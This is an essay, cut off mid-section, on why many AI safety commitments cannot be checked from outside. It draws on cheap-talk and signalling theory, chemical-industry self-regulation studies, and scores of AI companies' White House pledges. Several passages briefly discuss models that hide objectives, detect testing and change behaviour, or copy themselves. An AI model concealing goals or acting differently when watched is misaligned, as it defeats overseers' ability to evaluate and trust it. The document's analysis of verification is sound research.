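# Unverifiable AI safety commitments and what they are worth

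## What makes a safety commitment unverifiable?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do or not do something to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Developers promise to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. Organisations that deploy models promise to keep them away from certain uses, and both promise to erase data. Some commitments are easy to check. If a company promises to publish its safety tests on the day it releases a model, anyone can look that day to see whether it has. Many others concern events inside a company or government, and nobody outside can find out whether it kept its promise.

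OpenAI makes a promise of this second sort to ChatGPT users. According to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, when a user deletes a saved conversation, it leaves the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. The exceptions are conversations already stripped of identifying information and separated from the account, and those OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* uses firmer wording, stating that deleted chats "are permanently removed" within 30 days.

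A user can confirm the first part by looking at the screen. To confirm the second, an outsider would need a list of everywhere OpenAI had stored the conversation, including backups, and erasure records that OpenAI could not have edited afterwards. The outsider would also need to see the security or legal reason for keeping anything that survived, and to establish that the list was complete. OpenAI may well delete every conversation on time, but the user cannot verify this.

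### Commitment, self-report and verification

A self-report is the promiser's own statement that it kept its commitment. Verification here means confirmation by an independent party, using evidence the promiser cannot freely shape. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true, and adds "third-party" when outsiders do the confirming. The condition about evidence matters as much as independence. If an outside reviewer reads only documents the company selected, the resulting report is not much better than a self-report.

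A safety commitment is unverifiable when nobody independent of whoever made it can confirm that it was kept. Verification seldom amounts to proof. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early report on the problem by researchers from universities, companies and civil society, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. How certain anyone can be depends on the claim.

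A developer may be keeping a commitment that no one else can verify. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, or if the evidence offered does not support the conclusion. They stress that a fragile claim may be true and useful. Verifying a commitment also does not guarantee safety. For example, a developer might write a safety case, which is a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and inspectors might confirm that it followed the plan exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the safety case would still need to make a good argument.

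### What the promises concern

Most commitments are about a model or the data used to train it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers of "closed-weight" models keep the weights to themselves. Their customers send requests to servers that the developer controls, so the developer can record the requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. If a customer has the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the developer sees only what the customer chooses to report. A developer that has published weights openly cannot withdraw them.

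A usage policy is a developer's rules for what customers may do with its model. In it, customers promise to obey the rules, and the developer promises to enforce them. A deletion pledge is a promise that specified data, or a model trained on it, has been or will be erased. Data and models need separate treatment because deleting a file does not change a model that has already learned from it.

Safety frameworks are more elaborate documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Most are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer says new precautions become necessary. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the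 version METR quotes, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The precautions include tighter security for the weights, limits on what users can get the model to do and, in eight of the twelve frameworks, a halt to development if safeguards are not ready. A red line is a level of ability or a use at which the party making the commitment has said it will stop or refuse.

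### Four different defects

Critics who call a commitment empty may mean that it is vague, unenforceable, unverified or unverifiable, and these problems have different remedies.

A vague commitment has no agreed test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives the example of a developer claiming that it will "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". No evidence could show a breach, because nobody has agreed on what would count as one. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to turn the text of pledges from 2023 into thirty yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies on them. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion.

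A developer may make a vague safety commitment because it cannot specify every danger in advance, not because it wants to evade scrutiny. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) describes a similar difficulty for a power plant that wants to buy pure coal from the mine next door for many years. The plant cannot specify purity in advance because there are too many possible impurities. Ten years later the one that matters is ash, which the contract does not mention. Likewise, the danger that turns out to matter for a developer that promises "safe" AI may be one that nobody has yet described. A company can make its promise easier to check by narrowing it, but the promise then covers less. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes, narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public usually cares about the general ones.

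An unenforceable commitment carries no penalty, but it can still be verifiable. A company that said it would publish a report and did not has visibly broken its promise, but if no law or contract applies, it may lose nothing except reputation. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) lists among the costs of contracting that courts must understand the terms and verify the relevant facts before they can enforce anything. A penalty clause therefore does little for a promise that is vague or impossible to check, whereas a promise with no penalty can be clear and open to inspection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three steps: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. An unverifiable promise fails at the first step because outsiders can't observe whether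 it was kept, while an unenforceable promise fails at the last because no body can impose consequences for breaking it.

The other two defects are the easiest to confuse, because both leave the public without an independent finding. A commitment is unverified if nobody has checked it. The evidence may be in public documents that no one has had the time or money to read. If nobody independent can check the commitment, it is unverifiable, and more effort from outside will not help until whoever made the promise grants access, someone invents a new method of checking, or the promise changes. Even a diligent search can leave it unclear which defect is present. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, and they acknowledge that a company could satisfy a commitment without publishing any evidence of it. A low score in such an exercise therefore shows that evidence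 is missing, not necessarily that a company broke its promise.

### What stands in the way

The most obvious obstacle is that outsiders cannot see the conduct. For example, a developer might promise to restrict how its own staff use its most capable model. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, which limits what anyone can learn by testing the products on sale. Use on a classified network is even harder to observe. If a defence ministry promises not to use a model for domestic surveillance and runs it on such a network, the logs that would show whether it kept the promise are secret by law, possibly from the developer too. Governments have the same problem when they try to verify each other's commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks on a treaty would miss a state's large non-public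 deployments, such as disinformation farms or cyberattack operations.

A promise that something does not exist is hard to verify even when inspectors have access. "No copy remains" is false if a single disk holds a copy. Searching a thousand disks and finding nothing makes the promise more believable, but only to the extent that the searchers know there were no other disks. Claims about a model's character can have the same form, such as a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues while concealing it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot establish this, because a model that hides the objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They consider behavioural testing often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on a specific capability or on demographic bias.

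Seth and Sankarapu also cite detectors that read a model's internal activity and catch 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in realistic test scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Running these detectors requires the model's weights and other internal data, which regulation did not give independent verifiers when the two wrote in May 2026. Full access would solve only part of the problem with negative claims, because Seth and Sankarapu judge the techniques too immature to solve it alone.

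An outsider cannot verify a promise about future action before the time comes to act. If a company says it will halt development at a certain threshold and no model has reached it, the commitment is neither kept nor broken. An outsider with access could examine the preparations, such as whether the company runs the relevant tests and whether anyone there has the authority to stop a project. This is evidence of readiness, but when the company has to decide, it may face commercial pressure that did not exist when it made the promise. The text may also change before then, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revision.

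Finally, the promiser often judges its own compliance. Under its safety framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds in its framework because they offer flexibility. There are good reasons for this discretion, since the science of measuring such risks is young and the developer knows its model best. But the company making the judgement also wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest that can pressure safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. In Hart's theory of contracts, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power Hart calls the residual right of control. A developer owns the model and wrote the framework, so it fills any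 gaps in the framework.

### Verifiable by whom?

Whether a commitment is verifiable depends on who is checking. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI's engineers can inspect the company's storage systems, but the user sees only that the chat has disappeared from a list. The table shows what different observers could typically see of three promises.

| Promise | The promiser | The other party | An overseer with legal access | The public |
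|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company will erase a user's chats within 30 days | Storage and backup records | The chat leaves the account | Records it can demand | The written policy |
| A ministry will not use a model for surveillance on its classified network | Its own logs | Little or nothing, if the developer has no access to the network | Logs, if its staff hold clearance | The announcement |
| A developer will halt at a capability threshold | Test results and internal discussion | The models it releases | Results the developer must hand over | The framework and any published summary |

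People who might want to check a claim differ in their computing resources as well as in their access to information. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists a user with sensitive documents to translate, a regulator tracing the cause of an accident, a developer who fears that competitors are cutting corners, and an academic who lacks the computing resources of industry. For that academic, a fully published claim about a very large model may be as hard to test as a secret one.

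Some proposals deliberately give some audiences more information than others. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a summarised or redacted version. In one developer's framework, examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company says it "may" give unredacted publications to vetted outside testers or appropriate government agencies. The assessors still gave the framework zero for third-party verification that its deployment safeguards meet the required standard, because the offer did not extend to checking those safeguards. Where such an arrangement does lead to a real check, the commitment is verified for the agency, while the public relies on the agency's word instead of the company's. That is an improvement only so far as the agency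 is independent and free to report bad news.

Seth and Sankarapu make this dependence on access more precise. They rank access on a five-step scale: observing behaviour, reading documentation, partial access to internals, full access to internals, and access embedded in the state. For each of 21 laws, policies and other governance instruments, they compare the access that the instrument's accepted evidence implicitly assumes (A) with the access that outside evaluators could routinely obtain under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 (V). An outsider can check a claim if V is at least as high as A; otherwise, they call the difference the audit gap. All seven instruments they studied most closely had a gap on at least one claim. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement, and a new access agreement can raise V even if the promise stays the same.

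Economists make a related distinction between observable facts, which the parties to a deal both know, and verifiable facts, which a court could establish. Hart describes a scheme, due to Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, for making observable facts verifiable. The coal mine announces its cost of production. If the power plant believes the true figure is lower, it can challenge the announcement. The mine then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to sell at a price halfway between the two figures. If the mine accepts, it exposes its lie, because the sale would lose money at the announced cost, and the power plant collects the fine. If the mine declines, the power plant must pay a fine for a false challenge. Under these rules, a rational mine announces its true cost. Hart knew of no case where anyone had used such a scheme, and it works only if the second party already knows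 the truth. A ChatGPT user has no private knowledge of OpenAI's backups and so has no basis for a challenge, which means the deletion promise is not even observable in the economists' sense.

Sometimes a developer cannot verify its own commitment either. Rost contrasts two kinds of opacity. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. If the maker disclosed it, a reviewer with statistical training could assess it. Recent advanced models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this problem. The detectors that Seth and Sankarapu cite suggest that examining a model's internals helps more than Rost allows, though their figures come from test scenarios. If the detectors do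 not work well enough in practice, a developer that promises its model has no hidden objective is promising something it has not been able to confirm.

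## Why would anyone believe a promise that cannot be checked?

Someone who cannot see whether a company kept a promise can still ask whether it had a reason to keep it. Economists have studied this question since the 1950s using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models mostly assume that everyone is self-interested. This makes them a demanding test, because a commitment that even a selfish firm would keep does not depend on the firm's good character.

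### When words alone are informative

Cheap talk is a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, and many AI safety commitments fit that description.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of messages that cannot be checked. A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the sender never reveals the exact truth unless the two sides want the same thing. At best, the sender reveals which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

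Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. For each side, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger, so the regulator can't believe them. But the developer can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator responds to "below" with restrictions of 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with safer models prefer the lower restrictions, and those with more dangerous models prefer the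 higher. If the developer wanted restrictions 0.25 lower instead, the regulator could learn nothing from its reports.

Only the firm knows whether it means to keep a safety promise, and often the public would hear the same promise either way, because sincere and insincere firms both want to be believed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* explains that when a sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, the receiver learns nothing. Even where interests overlap, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make messages informative.

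Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that cheap talk can still be credible, though it does not generally lead to good outcomes. When a developer warns a hospital that its model makes mistakes with drug doses, the hospital has good reason to believe the warning because both want to avoid an accident. Many people also dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and information that the listener can verify at the other. In between, lying is possible but has some downside for the liar, so people exaggerate but their claims still carry information. A promise from managers who hate to lie belongs somewhere in between, though outsiders cannot see how much the managers hate it.

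### Signals that an insincere firm would not send

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could identify productive workers before hiring them. In a simple version of his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive workers 0.75, so only the more productive workers do it. Employers can therefore identify the more productive workers by their education, even if it teaches them nothing.

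LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009) stresses that, for a signal to work, it must cost less for the more productive workers. If education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would buy it and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a firm can support a safety promise with an act that would cost an insincere firm more than a sincere one. Opening records to outsiders takes staff time at any firm, but a firm that is breaking its promise also risks exposure.

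Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, a promise is weak evidence of sincerity if insincere firms are almost as likely to make it. Suppose 100 of 200 firms are sincere, so that the chance that any one of them is sincere starts at 50 per cent. If all the sincere firms and 90 of the insincere ones make a safety promise, then 100 of the 190 firms making it are sincere, and hearing the promise raises the chance only to about 53 per cent. If the promise comes with access to the firm's records, which all the sincere firms but only 20 of the insincere ones would grant, then 100 of the 120 firms offering it are sincere, and the chance rises to about 83 per cent.

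Some sincere firms would refuse access because they fear leaks of trade secrets or security details. If only 60 of the 100 sincere firms would grant it, the chance that a firm granting access is sincere falls to 75 per cent. Of the 120 firms that refuse, 40 are sincere, so a refusal suggests insincerity but is far from proof of it. A sincere firm may also break its promise later, when keeping it becomes expensive.

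CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines them more broadly than Spence's model does, as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. It describes four mechanisms:

- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test models.
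- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret is one example.

Some of these mechanisms are more useful than others for a promise that outsiders cannot check. A public commitment constrains a company only if the audience would notice a breach. A testing facility costs money, but it may also help an insincere firm build better products. Ongoing verification is more convincing because it threatens only firms with something to hide. CSET acknowledges that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that the transparency needed for a clear signal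 can conflict with privacy and security.

Disagreements about real signals are often about what an insincere firm would have done. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model generally, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. It gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Giving up sales looks like a costly signal. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* takes a sceptical view, calling the decision "Scare, hype, release", a routine it traces back to OpenAI's handling of its GPT-2 model in 2019. If the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, an insincere firm would have done the same, and the decision should hardly change anyone's mind about Anthropic.

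Support for regulation raises the same difficulty. In September 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new AI rules, but that they "would be good for his business over the long-term", as Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Both may be true, but a proposal that would also benefit an insincere firm is poor evidence that the person making it is sincere.

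### Binding oneself

A promiser can also change its own incentives so that it would be worse off breaking the promise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so does not bind him, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and he can convince the seller by showing him the bet.

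Schelling called this "the power to bind oneself" and compared it to burning the bridges behind you. In the same essay, he observed that a corporation benefits from its "right" to be sued, because others will rely on promises from a party they can sue.

An AI developer could make a similar bet by signing a contract to pay a large sum if it releases a model above a stated danger level without agreed safeguards. But the buyer's bet works because the price of a house is easy to check, whereas often only the developer has the evidence about its model and safeguards. Most safety frameworks bind a company even less than such a contract would, because the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its commitment to pause. A company binds itself more tightly if it hands the decision to someone it does not control.

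### Reputation and the chance of being caught

A firm that deals with the same customers, employees and regulators for years can lose their trust by breaking a promise. Whether this is enough to keep it honest depends on how likely they are to find out. A purely self-interested firm keeps its word only if

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss if the breach is detected, and *G* is the gain from the breach. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 50, the chance of detection must be at least 20 per cent. At 10 per cent the expected loss is only 5, and breaking the promise pays.

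The loss can come from future business rather than a fine. Suppose trust is worth 5 a year to the firm indefinitely, and the firm discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. Losing that trust then costs the firm 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 today. If the firm thinks only the next five years matter, perhaps because it expects the race to build advanced AI to be over by then, the same trust is worth only about 19, and the required chance of detection rises from 20 to about 53 per cent. Reputation therefore works least well on firms that believe a decisive moment is close, as some AI developers do.

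Larger penalties can make up for weak detection. Doubling the loss to 100 halves the required chance of detection to 10 per cent. But no penalty is large enough if detection is impossible, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

Outsiders who cannot confirm that a company is keeping a promise may still learn that it broke it, through an accident, a leaked document or an employee who speaks out. The longer a breach lasts, the more likely this becomes. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent each year, it reaches 27 per cent after three years. With a total gain of 10 and a loss of 50 whenever exposure comes, the expected loss is 5 if the breach is over in one year and about 13.5 if it must stay secret for three, so a breach that is worthwhile in the first case may not be in the second.

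### A test in the chemical industry

In 1989, American chemical companies made safety promises that no outsider checked, and economists later measured what happened. Public opinion had turned against the whole industry after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Jennifer Nash has observed that trade associations tend to impose codes of conduct in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to join Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes told companies to reduce pollution but not by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result.

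King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. After the programme began, between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any one time, and they owned about a third of the plants. The study was possible because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked whether each firm did better or worse than that estimate.

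Members were dirtier than comparable firms at the start and improved no faster. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes was about 0.4. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could show real progress without doing better than firms that had promised nothing. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad firms look alike.

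Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised the method. Firms chose whether to join, and those that did may have been the ones that found it hardest to cut pollution. Some of the production data were also unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for self-selection by using the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they still found no reduction in pollution relative to output from membership, and some versions of the analysis showed an increase.

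The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent, though a second method gave a reduction of only 0.66. The programme did not yet require outside certification, so the promises may have changed behaviour without it. One plausible explanation is that a company's interests are closer to the public's on accidents, because an explosion damages its own plant and is hard to hide, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

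From 2005 the programme required members to obtain certification from independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have had some effect, but these results don't support the idea that adding an auditor is enough.

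The auditors' criteria may explain this. According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require it to reach a particular level of emissions. The association had also never expelled a member for non-compliance, so *L* remained doubtful even if *p* went up. An AI company could likewise pass an audit of its safety procedures without anyone confirming that it had kept its promises about particular models.

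King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a regulator. The institute twice passed its private assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate firms and punish them. They also warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in the many industries where companies do not have to report as much.

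### The case for promising anyway

The calculations above leave out sincere motives. If breaking its word costs a firm *c* in guilt, internal conflict or lost self-respect, the condition becomes

*p* × *L* + *c* ≥ *G*

With the same gain of 10 and loss of 50, a firm for which *c* is 5 will keep its promise even if the chance of detection is only 10 per cent. If *c* is 10, it will keep its promise even if there is no chance of detection. Defenders of uncheckable promises can argue that making the promise raises *c*, the chance of detection *p* or the loss *L*, even if outsiders learn very little from hearing it.

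A promise that cannot be checked might still change what a company does by creating internal rules. Once a company has written that it will run a certain test before release, an engineer can insist on the test without arguing for it from scratch, and a manager who wants to skip it has to explain why. King and Lenox describe how industry codes might change what firms value and what they do routinely. Their pollution results suggest that this effect was too weak to overcome the incentives, while their accident results are more encouraging. Internal rules probably help most where managers already have their own reasons to comply, and an insincere company can write the same rules and ignore them.

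A promise can also attract employees who care about it. They raise *c*, because they may object or resign if the company breaks its word, and they raise *p*, because some may tell outsiders. But an insincere firm also wants talented staff and can make the same promise to get them. Its new employees may later make the promise harder to break, but only if they can see the relevant decisions and are willing to act. A critical post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, asks Anthropic's staff to state in advance what evidence would make them leave. An answer would give the company's leaders a clearer idea of what they would lose by breaking a promise.

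Another argument is that a company cannot remove a published promise to stop at a certain danger level without someone noticing. This is an advantage over saying nothing, but the wrong firm can be punished. A company that openly withdraws a promise it no longer intends to keep is criticized immediately, while one that leaves the text in place and quietly ignores it may never be caught. If critics treat every withdrawal as the worst possible outcome, they give companies a reason to break their promises quietly instead.

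A published promise raises *L*, the company's loss if it is caught, because critics, journalists and legislators can quote it. Careless conduct looks worse when the company has said in writing that it would not behave that way. But the larger loss is still multiplied by the chance of detection. In the worked example, where that chance is 10 per cent, the promise would have to double the loss from 50 to 100 before a selfish firm kept its word.

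These benefits come with the risk that people believe the promise too readily. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that after the chemical industry set up Responsible Care, its self-regulatory program, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. Some of that protection was deserved if the program reduced accidents, but members had done no better than non-members on pollution. An uncheckable promise does the least damage when its audience treats it as weak evidence and not as a substitute for regulation or inspection.

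## How well have AI companies kept the pledges that outsiders can partly check?

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies. Researchers checking these companies' pledges rely mainly on what the companies publish, with some help from journalists and former staff.

### The White House commitments of 2023

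In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they agreed to report publicly what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House did not set up a system to monitor these commitments.

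Wang and colleagues took the wording of their thirty yes-or-no indicators directly from the commitments and scored all 16 companies on each one, giving 480 scores. They searched documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. Some of the wording was so broad that they had to define their own test. For example, they decided that a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if its documents name such a team and indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act on risks, a test that only Google and Inflection passed.

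OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent. Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67. The other ten companies all scored 53 per cent or less, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored 13. In the published version of the study, Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 per cent.

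The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They may behave better than the rest, be better at producing documents that earn points, or both. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices covering the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

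A zero here means only that the search found no sufficient document; the company may still have protected its weights. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and describing their defences in detail may help someone steal the weights.

A company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence that it broke the promise if companies that keep it usually say so. Suppose half of all companies run an insider-threat programme and only a fifth of those mention it publicly. Of every 100 companies, 40 have a programme but don't mention it and 50 have none, so a silent company still has a 44 per cent chance of having one. A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, has to be publicised to attract reports. If half of all companies run one and 95 per cent of those advertise it, a silent company has only about a 5 per cent chance of having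 one. In the study, eight companies scored zero on bounties and the average was 34 per cent. Those zeros are better evidence of broken promises than the zeros on weight security, even though the average score was higher for bounties.

The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies passed because they made no models that generate either. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The September 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best one the company had already produced,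 so a company that never built a stronger model arguably had little to comply with.

Examining a single pledge closely can show more than a score does. In July 2024, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined AI companies' bug bounties for the Transformer article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, although the commitments covered them. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman still thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, because the wording was so loose that even a bounty with large gaps arguably complied.

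Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments mentioned explicitly. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically but did assess its models' ability to hack autonomously, which one could consider a precursor to self-copying.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), draws on more kinds of evidence and leaves more to judgement. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected company documents, test results, press reports and answers to a survey, which five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators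 as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | White House pledges met (Wang and colleagues, 2024 evidence) | Overall grade (2026 index) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- | D- | D |
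| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | did not sign | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | did not sign | F | F | D- |

The two exercises put the four companies they share in nearly the same order, though 80 per cent sounds better than a C+. The reviewers graded whether a company's practices were good enough, not whether it had kept its promises, so a company could keep a weak promise and still deserve a poor grade. DeepSeek's F therefore doesn't mean the reviewers found that it had broken a promise.

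Some indicators depend on agreement with the institute. Of the ten on information sharing, one records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban could lose marks without breaking any promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute published the evidence but kept each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much one harsh reviewer affected an average.

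The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It did not try to grade how well they protect their model weights, because they disclose so little about it. Its best-supported finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new texts.

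### Promises with a visible outcome

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Outsiders could not check the percentage because they did not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured or how much the team received.

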